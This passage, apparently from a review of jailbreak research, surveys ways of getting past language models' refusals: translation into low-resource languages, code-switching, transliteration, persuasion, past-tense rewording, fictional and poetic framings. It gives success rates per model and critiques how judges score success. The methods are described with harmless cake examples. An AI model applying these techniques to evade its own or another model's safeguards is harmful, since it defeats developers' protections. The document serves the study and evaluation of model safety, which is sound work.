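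| Model and attack | English | Chinese | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, logic | 61.0% | 61.5% | 54.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, tuned prompt | 15.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain | 6.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, logic | 6.0% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
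| Claude Sonnet 4, tuned prompt | 0.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 13.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain | 6.0% | 15.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, logic | 74.0% | 53.5% | 63.0% | 30.5% | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned prompt | 94.5% | 85.0% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 60.0% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, English was the safest of the ten languages when these requests were sent plainly, but the least safe with the logic jailbreak and the second least safe, after German, with the tuned prompt. Atil and colleagues suggest that the model understands a complicated prompt best in the languages it knows best. If so, the jailbreaks may have worked less well in Telugu because the model couldn't follow them as well, which would resemble the results for ciphers.

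The result was the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4. The tuned prompt never worked in English but worked on almost half of the requests in Chinese, Turkish and Swahili. One request was for a way to disable the GPS tracker on a rental scooter. In English the model detected the trick and declined, but in Turkish it gave instructions. Chinese is a high-resource language, so a shortage of ordinary training text can't explain the difference. Whatever Anthropic did to make the model resist this kind of prompt worked much better in English.

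Ifebi and colleagues tested requests in 18 languages and also varied how they were written. In code-switching, they translated only the words that made a request harmful and left the rest in English, much like writing "How do I bake a gâteau?" In transliteration, they translated the whole request and then spelled it in another script, so that the Korean word for cake, 케이크, became "keikeu".

Full translation worked best in the languages with the least training data. On Llama, it succeeded on 97% of requests in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba, compared with an average of about 8% in English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French. The success rate of code-switching varied less between languages. On Aya, it succeeded on 62% of requests in both Yoruba and Zulu. Transliteration raised the rate to 97% or more for Chinese, Hindi and Korean on Llama.

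Translating a request into another language and back before the final translation also made jailbreaks succeed more often. The success rate rose from 15% to 48% for Hindi on Llama, and from 14% to 51% for Korean on Aya. The researchers think the changed wording makes the harm harder to detect.

These rates are probably too high, because any answer that the judge didn't class as a refusal counted as a success, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would count. The gap between 96.0% and 2.7% in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues' translation tests showed how much the scoring rule can change the result. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, avoids part of the problem by putting answers that miss the point in a separate category from refusals and jailbreaks.

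One of the transliteration results is also hard to believe. On Qwen, the success rate for Yoruba fell from 75% with ordinary translation to zero when the text was converted to Latin letters. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should change little apart from the accents. The drop looks more like a problem with the conversion or the scoring than a sign that the model had become safer.

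### Conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. All seven were old by the time the study appeared in May 2026. When the models were sent 47 single requests from MultiJail, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili.

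Marx and Dunaiski contrast this with a rate of 83.5% that Deng and colleagues found for Swahili on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and conclude that translation alone has become much less effective. But the 83.5% can only come from the tests with the AIM template. Requests without the template in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese averaged 14.9% on that model, and Bengali alone had a rate of 28.3%, so the rate for Swahili can't have been above 16.5%. The decline for Swahili was therefore much smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest.

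They also translated 55 whole conversations from English. People had written these to spread a harmful request over several messages, and each had jailbroken a model. Native speakers then improved the opening messages and continued the conversations, adapting to the model's replies.

| Language | Translated automatically, range across models | Translated automatically, average | Human testers, average |
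|---|---|---|---|
| English (not translated) | 52.7–83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8–70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 21.8–58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 21.8–58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% |

The conversations worked far better than single requests, but were less effective on average when translated. The often-quoted range of 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 83.6% (GPT-4o mini) is for English.

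Human testers raised the overall average from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski take this as evidence that poor translation had weakened the attack, especially in Xhosa and Zulu, where models often gave irrelevant or garbled answers. Better translation probably helped, but the testers' results rose by 15 percentage points in English, which needed no translation, and by less in Xhosa and Zulu. The testers could adapt to refusals, and they tried only three models, leaving out the resistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. Either difference could explain much of the improvement.

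The overall average also includes English, and Afrikaans probably counts for more in the human figure because it had the most conversations. With the four African languages weighted equally, the average rose from 56.6% to 68.1%. Individual skill also mattered: one Zulu tester succeeded 29% of the time and another 79%.

### Whether a fix carries over to other languages

Blocking one language may leave most others usable for jailbreaks. Suppose that after Yong and colleagues' study, OpenAI had made GPT-4 refuse every request in Zulu but changed nothing else. Scottish Gaelic alone would still have worked on 43% of the requests. If successes in Gaelic and the study's other two languages were independent, an attacker who tried all three would have succeeded on about 66%, compared with 79% before the fix. Code-switching and transliteration add more versions of each language.

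A fix that works in English may not work in other languages. A developer who retested the tuned prompt on Claude Sonnet 4 only in English, for example, would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune to it.

Refusals do transfer between languages to some extent, since GPT-4 refused 99% of the requests in Italian. Plain translation has also become less effective in several languages. Atil and colleagues later tested the same 520 AdvBench requests that Yong and colleagues had used. The success rate for Bengali was 13.3% on GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.8% on GPT-4o in 2025, and the rate for Arabic fell from 3.7% to 0.2%. The two studies used different judges, but the drop in Bengali is too large to dismiss. OpenAI may have added refusal training in more languages, or the newer model may be better at applying what it learned in English.

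Deng and colleagues tested how well a small amount of multilingual refusal training works. They made 50 example exchanges in English, about a third of them harmful requests with safe replies, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate them into the nine other MultiJail languages. Fine-tuning the model on the resulting 500 examples cut its average rate of harmful answers to plain requests in the nine languages from 10.2% to 4.0%. When the requests used the AIM template, the rate fell from 80.9% to 60.0%, a smaller proportional drop.

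As the researchers increased the share of harmful requests in the training examples, the model became safer but less accurate on ordinary reasoning questions. They suspect this was because the replies in the examples were too brief, often just a refusal with a short explanation. They tested only the languages they had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also be safer in others, such as Zulu. SeaLLM-v2, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, was safer in those languages than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but its training also targeted those languages.

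*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages, found that a model's results in English did not predict how safe it was in other languages. Translating an English test set is also an imperfect check. On one test set, using requests with local details instead of direct translations lowered the success rate for five of seven leading open models but raised it for others, including Apertus 8B. Safeguard classifiers can have the same gap between languages if their training data is mostly in one language. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) tries to address this with a detector trained on 11 languages.

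Few tests cover close to 59 languages. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, said that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide. The Forum also said that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. It warned that English-only tests may underestimate the dangerous knowledge a model can provide, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages.

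Governments have started to test models in more languages, but on a small scale. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, that covered two open-weight models in ten languages. Developers' voluntary commitments at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 included multilingual evaluations for the first time, according to *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026).

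## Past tense, persuasion and poetry, from 2024

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) notes that perplexity filters catch unreadable prompts fairly easily. A developer can also block well-known role-play scripts by their shared wording. From 2024, researchers studied jailbreaks in fluent language with no fixed wording, in which the user gives a reason for asking, changes the tense, or turns the request into a story or poem.

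### Persuasion

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from social science research, including logical appeals, expert endorsements, compliments and threats. Its example of a logical appeal is an argument for quitting smoking that lists the diseases smoking causes and the minutes of life lost to each cigarette. If a chatbot refused to discuss cake, a user might write: "Studies show that children learn chemistry best in the kitchen. How would my daughter and I bake a cake?"

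The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request using a named technique. They first turned 42 harmful requests into 33,600 prompts and tested these on another copy of GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 requests in plain form. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a success. Logical appeals and appeals to authority were among the best techniques, succeeding more than 60% of the time on some subjects. Threats generally did poorly.

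The study's best-known result is a success rate of over 92% on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, in a second test with 50 requests. The attack went through all 40 techniques up to ten times, so each request could get 400 tries. With that many independent tries, a 0.63% chance of success on each is enough to reach 92%. With at most 120 tries, the attack's success rate was 88% on GPT-4, where PAIR's was 54%, and zero on two Claude models.

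Single persuasion techniques do much worse on recent models. *The Trojan Knowledge* (2025) tested five individually and found success rates of at most 12% on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and zero on Claude Haiku 4.5. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that one-shot persuasion worked on 0.42% of requests with Claude Fable 5 and 3.00% with Claude Opus 4.8. These tests allowed far fewer tries than Zeng and colleagues did, so part of the drop comes from the test method.

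A team led from the University of Pennsylvania got much higher rates, but with milder requests. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini. According to GeekWire, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a drug. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. This combined figure is weak evidence about dangerous requests, because an insult that the user has asked for harms nobody.

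The full study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used only drug requests. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on, in 126,000 conversations. For each of seven principles of persuasion, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. If the authority test were about a cake recipe, a famous pastry chef would ask for it in the persuasive prompt and a stranger would ask for it in the control.

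Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Having a sister ask instead of a stranger raised it from 23% to 45%, and praising the model's explanations raised it from 19% to 26%. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from first getting an answer to an easier question about a related substance. This may not be persuasion in the usual sense, because the conversation then contains an example of the model complying, as in many-shot jailbreaking.

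The matched controls make this study better evidence that persuasion has an effect than a comparison with plain requests would. But the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always discussed, including a barbiturate and a benzodiazepine. Slight persuasion can change the answer to a borderline request without affecting one the model firmly refuses. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more compliant under all seven principles in this study, yet the five techniques in *The Trojan Knowledge* never worked on it.

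### The past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) describes an attack that rewrites harmful requests as questions about the past, just as "How do I bake a cake?" might become "How did people bake cakes?" Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests this way, up to 20 times each, and counted a request as answered if any version worked. They used three judges: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B with stricter instructions that required specific details, and a keyword rule. The table gives results from the first two.

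| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Repeated tries explain only part of this, since a single past-tense version worked on 57% of requests with GPT-4o. The attack also needed no knowledge of the target. GCG is an older and much more complex attack. Its suffixes, which researchers had tuned on another model, worked on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% with the newer GPT-4o, according to the Llama judge.

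Rewriting a request in the past tense often changes more than the tense. "Write an advert for my cake" might become "How did people advertise cakes?", which is a request for an explanation instead of an advert. The future-tense versions are also questions, so their results help to separate the two changes. On GPT-4o they worked on 61% of requests, so much of the effect there probably didn't depend on the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drop from 53% with the past tense to 5% with the future tense suggests that the tense itself mattered a great deal.

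### Training the weakness away

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests with a short refusal. They fine-tuned the model on all 394 examples, mixed with a different amount of ordinary conversation each time, and tested it on the other 50 requests. To measure over-refusal, they sent it 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

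| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations, roughly | Past-tense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Fewer than 400 examples were enough to stop the attack on requests the model had not seen in training. But the first mix to bring the success rate to zero also made the model refuse 22 of the 100 harmless requests. The 2% mix was a better compromise, leaving the model about as resistant as Llama 3 8B. The attack had a 27% success rate against Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of the harmless requests. The researchers expect more data to improve the trade-off further.

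So a developer who knows about this weakness can easily remove it, though doing so without side effects takes more work. The experiment doesn't show whether similar weaknesses would disappear too, because the researchers didn't report trying other kinds of rewording on the fine-tuned model. They also didn't report how it handled innocent questions about history, where one would expect the most wrongful refusals.

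Developers also have to apply the fix to new products. OpenAI released o1-preview about two months after the study first appeared, and the attack still worked on 78% of requests, although the answers tended to be less specific. OpenAI may have finished most of the training before it could react to the study. An input filter blocked 78% of the direct requests to the o1 models but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

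Past-tense prompts still worked on some image generators two years later. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) strengthened the historical framing after each refusal and reported headline success rates of 83% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 67% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. In a separate comparison, the average across three models was lower, at 62.3%, and fell to 33.8% without the adaptive steps.

### Stories and poems

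A user can justify a request by making it part of a story. To get a cake recipe, for example, they might claim to be writing a film and ask for a realistic scene in which a baker teaches an apprentice. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to write framings like this automatically. Its 529 training examples paired harmful requests with hand-made framings that had worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

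Ntais tested one framing for each of 200 other requests. The success rate was 81.0% on gpt-oss-20b, 79.5% on Llama 3, 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the framings, the success rate on gpt-oss-20b was 1.5%. The rates with framings are probably somewhat high, because the test requests and most of the training requests came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, and because Ntais counted answers from Llama 3 as successes even when a separate filter deleted them.

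A jailbreak written as a poem needn't give the model a reason to comply. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene ending in an instruction. Their harmless example describes a baker's oven and ends with "Describe the method, line by measured line, that shapes a cake whose layers intertwine." They sent each harmful poem once to each of 25 models. Three open-weight models judged the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample.

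The poems worked 62% of the time on average, from zero on GPT-5 nano to 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the paper's tables labels them the "top 20", so they may be the best of a larger set. In a more informative test, DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark into poems, and the researchers sent both the originals and the poems to every model.

| Developer | Prose | Poem |
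|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

"Universal" overstates the poems' success. They failed more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to poems than to prose. The judges also used a looser standard than Zeng and colleagues did, counting any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer contained no usable instructions.

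Within the GPT-5 family, larger models were more vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against nano, 3.7% against mini and 6.1% against the full model. A small model may not understand the request because it misses what a metaphor refers to, just as it may not understand a request written in cipher.

Resistance to poems did not carry over to a related attack. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful procedures in science fiction stories and asked models to analyse the plot using the folklorist Vladimir Propp's scheme for folktales. In a harmless version, an old baker gives the hero a recipe, and the user asks for a detailed account of the "guidance" the hero receives. OpenAI's models gave unsafe answers 35% to 57% of the time. Anthropic's averaged 47.5%, compared with 30% on the hand-written poems.

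The reported average across 26 models was 71.3%. According to the table that breaks this figure down by subject, it covers the ten best prompts, so the average for all 40 stories may be lower. The stories already contained some of the harmful procedure, so a model that repeated it failed to refuse but may have told the attacker little that was new.

### Style or intent

There are two main explanations for why rewording works. Refusal may depend on surface style, such as blunt phrasing and alarming words, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation. Or the rewording may make the user's intent ambiguous. Historians ask how people made weapons, and novelists ask how a character would commit a crime, so answering may be reasonable given what the model has been told.

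The best evidence for the first explanation comes from poetry. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, removed poetic devices from harmful poems and added them to prose, using the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. No single device was essential. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but only because the rhyme had required replacing a typically blocked word with a milder one. Moving the harmful vocabulary from the prose into the poems changed the results consistently, but swapping neutral words did not.

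They also trained a simple classifier on the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt. The classifier distinguished poems from prose 98.5% of the time, but correctly predicted whether an answer would be safe only about 66% of the time. The attention patterns evidently reflected the form of the text, so a failure to detect that it was a poem can't explain the jailbreaks. The results come from one fairly small model, and each test of a device used only 30 pairs of prompts. Replacing an explicit word with a metaphor can also make a request vaguer, so even this experiment doesn't fully separate style from intent.

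The past-tense results fit both explanations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion favour the first, arguing that refusal training contained too few past-tense examples. The attack's weaker results on subjects such as harassment and sexual content, where telltale words are harder to avoid, support their argument. But o1-preview's reasoning summaries often included a statement that the request might be harmful, and the model still answered because the request was framed as a question about history.

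Stories and claims about the user's job support the ambiguous-intent explanation more directly, since they add an innocent purpose without necessarily hiding the subject. In *ADVERSA* (2026), presenting a request as graduate research worked on the first try with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the study held only five conversations with each model. Ntais suggests that an apparently legitimate setting makes a request seem acceptable, and that the model puts the creative task ahead of safety, which is close to Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives.

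Persuasion depends more on the argument than on its exact words. When Zeng and colleagues had a model paraphrase the persuasive prompts, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 92% to 60%. A model trained to reduce each prompt to its basic request cut the rate to 2%, but also lowered GPT-4's score on a general test of helpfulness from 8.97 to 6.65 out of 10.

But neither explanation fits all of the Pennsylvania results. The question and the drug's name stayed the same whether a sister or a stranger was asking, and being someone's sister is no evidence of a harmless purpose. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing that people are more accommodating towards relatives and experts. Reasoning did not remove the effect, even though the models sometimes wrote that the user was trying to flatter them.

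If changing the style of a request gets past a model's refusals, the developer can train the model on more kinds of wording, including harmless examples in the same styles to limit over-refusal. Ambiguous intent is harder to address because a historian and an attacker can send the same question, and the developer has to decide how much detail to give them both.

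## Whether reported successes gave useful answers, 2024 to 2026

A model can comply with a harmful request but give a useless answer. Many early jailbreak papers didn't check for this. They used a keyword rule, which takes little compute and is easy to reproduce but can count nonsense as a success. Others used moderation classifiers, which look for harmful language. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that toxic answers may not address the request and that harmful answers can use neutral language.

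One dataset in Mu's study shows how far a keyword rule can overcount successes. It holds 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of jailbreak, with all explicit refusals removed. A keyword rule would count nearly all of them as successes, but human labelers counted only 73 (22%). The dataset was meant to contain hard cases, so the success share may be higher in other datasets.

### StrongREJECT

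In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues first tried to reproduce a well-known result from Yong and colleagues, who had reported that GPT-4 answered 43% of harmful requests in Scottish Gaelic. Yong and colleagues had printed the start of one answer, which seemed to explain how to make a bomb. Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same request three times and read the full answers. All three began much like the printed one, then gave advice such as collecting pieces of wood, metal or plastic and putting them together. Yong and colleagues had labelled answers by hand rather than with the keyword rule, but they had counted any on-topic answer as a success.

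StrongREJECT asks a judge model how useful an answer would be to the person who wanted it. The formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the judge's marks from 1 to 5 are rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose a chatbot that should refuse to discuss cake gives a recipe with exact quantities but an odd oven temperature. If the judge gives it 5 for specificity and 3 for how convincing it is, these rescale to 1 and 0.5, giving a score of 0.75. The answer "Combine some ingredients and heat them" scores 0, because the judge is told to treat an answer with no specific help as a refusal.

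The researchers also assembled 313 new and existing requests for StrongREJECT, because many requests in earlier sets were poor tests. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests ask how to make a bomb. Another set includes the question "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without listing any symptoms. A person with internet access could find the answers to the StrongREJECT requests within an hour. This makes responses easier to grade, but a response can get a high score without containing anything hard to find.

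To test the judges, five people rated 1,361 answers to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. The table compares some of the automatic judges with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from −1 (exact reverse) to 1 (perfect match).

| Judge | Average error | Match with human ranking |
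|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's own judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The keyword rule's scores were too high by almost half the scale. It also tended to rank less useful jailbreaks above more useful ones, so readers couldn't use it to tell which method was better.

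Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Only two methods, PAIR and the persuasive prompts of Zeng and colleagues, averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. Most of the others did far worse than their inventors had reported. However, an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95 on GPT-4o. That figure is somewhat inflated, because picking the highest of 37 scores favors answers that the judge mistakenly scored too high.

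A low score can mean that the model refused to help or that it was unable to. To test ability alone, the researchers ran the same jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open-weight model whose makers had removed its refusal training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so adding one can change only the quality of its answers. The researchers also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave these to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. This would explain why judges that looked mainly for refusals had scored jailbreaks too highly.

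### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a wrong answer can score well. Only an expert can check instructions for a weapon, and even an expert can't tell how good the answer would have been without the jailbreak. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 school maths problems and some harder competition problems.

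They made the models refuse in three ways:

- A system prompt told the model not to answer questions on the subject. With this, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school maths problems.
- Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse the subject. The same model then refused 95.5%.
- GPT-4o rewrote maths problems to be about bombs, drugs and other alarming subjects, keeping the numbers the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these because of its own refusal training.

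An odd story might make a math problem harder even without a jailbreak, so the researchers wrote a third version of each problem, about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that version.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy.

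The second accuracy covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. With the system-prompt ban in place, PAIR had a tax of 91%, so only about 8% of the answers it obtained were right.

Other methods barely reduced accuracy, including many-shot jailbreaking, fine-tuning the refusals away, and a simple instruction cancelling the ban. This suggests that the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from the training or instructions that made the model refuse. On the hardest competition problems, the model lost more than 80% of its accuracy under PAIR, and more than 40% under each of translation and TAP, a tree-of-attacks method.

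A method's success rate poorly predicted how much accuracy the model lost. Many-shot jailbreaking preserved accuracy but got past the ban on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. On the alarming maths problems, PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. That loss was far smaller than the 91% on Llama. The Haiku test is the closest to a real jailbreak because it relied on Anthropic's own refusal training.

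PAIR was among the best methods in Souly and colleagues' test and had the highest tax in this one. These results are compatible because PAIR's attacking model rewrites the request until a judge rates the attack a success, and it can lose a number or a condition on the way. The target may then give a confident, detailed answer to a slightly different question. This ruins an answer in maths, but an answer to a general request for advice can still be useful after heavy rewording. However, TAP also had a substantial tax, even though the researchers told its attacking model not to change the essential information.

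Nikolić and colleagues also tested Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The tax was about as high on the largest model as on the smaller ones, so they concluded that greater ability doesn't reduce it.

### Smaller losses on newer models

A year later, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with Claude models. They put harmless science questions into 28 jailbreaks, many of which came from people who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. The questions came from five multiple-choice tests covering graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), biology related to weapons (WMDP), laboratory protocols, virology and DNA cloning. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best result. They did the same for the plain questions.

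The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak, then average accuracy with one. The last column is the average share of accuracy lost across all five tests.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP biology | DNA cloning | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 18.6% |
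| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss on Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions. On the other four tests, its average loss was only 3.5%. Even on cloning, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better answers from a jailbroken frontier model than from a weaker model that answers freely.

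The loss depended heavily on the method. Haiku 4.5 lost a good deal under role play and other jailbreaks that leave the question readable, but the larger models lost less than 10% under most of them. Complicated ciphers still impaired the larger models, though less with each generation, while the best ones could handle Base64, Morse code and leetspeak with little loss. Jailbreaks that added more tokens generally caused larger losses (rank correlation 0.69).

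Boundary Point Jailbreaking caused one of the smallest losses in accuracy on most of the models. This automated attack searches for text to put in front of the question so that a safeguard classifier lets it through. The question itself stays the same, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost about 2% of its accuracy. The strings that fooled the classifier best did not reduce accuracy more than the others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a frontier model less capable.

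Results may differ on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on 30 biology tasks, searching the web and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%. ROT13 lowered it by 1.7% and one many-shot attack by 75.6%. When a jailbreak used a cipher, the researchers told the agent to stay in it throughout, but the agent kept reverting to plain text, so a better-designed attack might have a larger or smaller effect.

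Zhu and colleagues' results only partly overturn those of Nikolić and colleagues. All 28 jailbreaks in the newer study were fixed templates or encodings, and none used a second model to rewrite the question as PAIR and TAP do. Although a more capable target can decode a harder cipher, it can't recover a number that the attacking model has deleted. The study also covers only Claude models, and most of its jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Its accuracy figures slightly overstate what an attacker would get, because an attacker wouldn't know which of the ten ways of asking had given the best answer. Still, the same trend appeared on almost every jailbreak, so a tax measured on a model from 2024 is probably too high for a recent one.

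### How much the judge and the number of tries matter

Researchers still disagree about what to count as a successful jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They judged the results with a keyword rule, a trained classifier and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Translation into low-resource languages scored 96.0% with the keyword rule, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language model. It ranked first of the eight methods with the first two judges and last with the third.

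The judges differed in more than strictness. DeepInception, which sets the request inside layers of fiction, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. Without human labels, it is unclear whether the classifier missed harmful answers told as stories or the other judge scored the stories too highly.

The number of tries could also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewords the request scored 64% and DeepInception scored 32%, but rewording used five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception produced a single answer. When the researchers allowed each method at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewording scored 16%. They also cut rewording from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

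They then sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. None had worked on a single try, according to any judge. After 100 tries, all 50 requests had succeeded at least once under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT-style judge. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. A jailbreak that gets 100 tries at this model should therefore beat a baseline of about 50%, even under a strict judge.

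These figures come from 50 AdvBench requests and three models of seven or eight billion parameters, and the researchers did not check their StrongREJECT-style judge against human labels. Models this small may understand Zulu or Guarani very poorly. Applying the drop from 96.0% to 2.7% to Yong and colleagues' results on GPT-4 would be a mistake, because their labellers had already put responses that only translated the request in a separate category.

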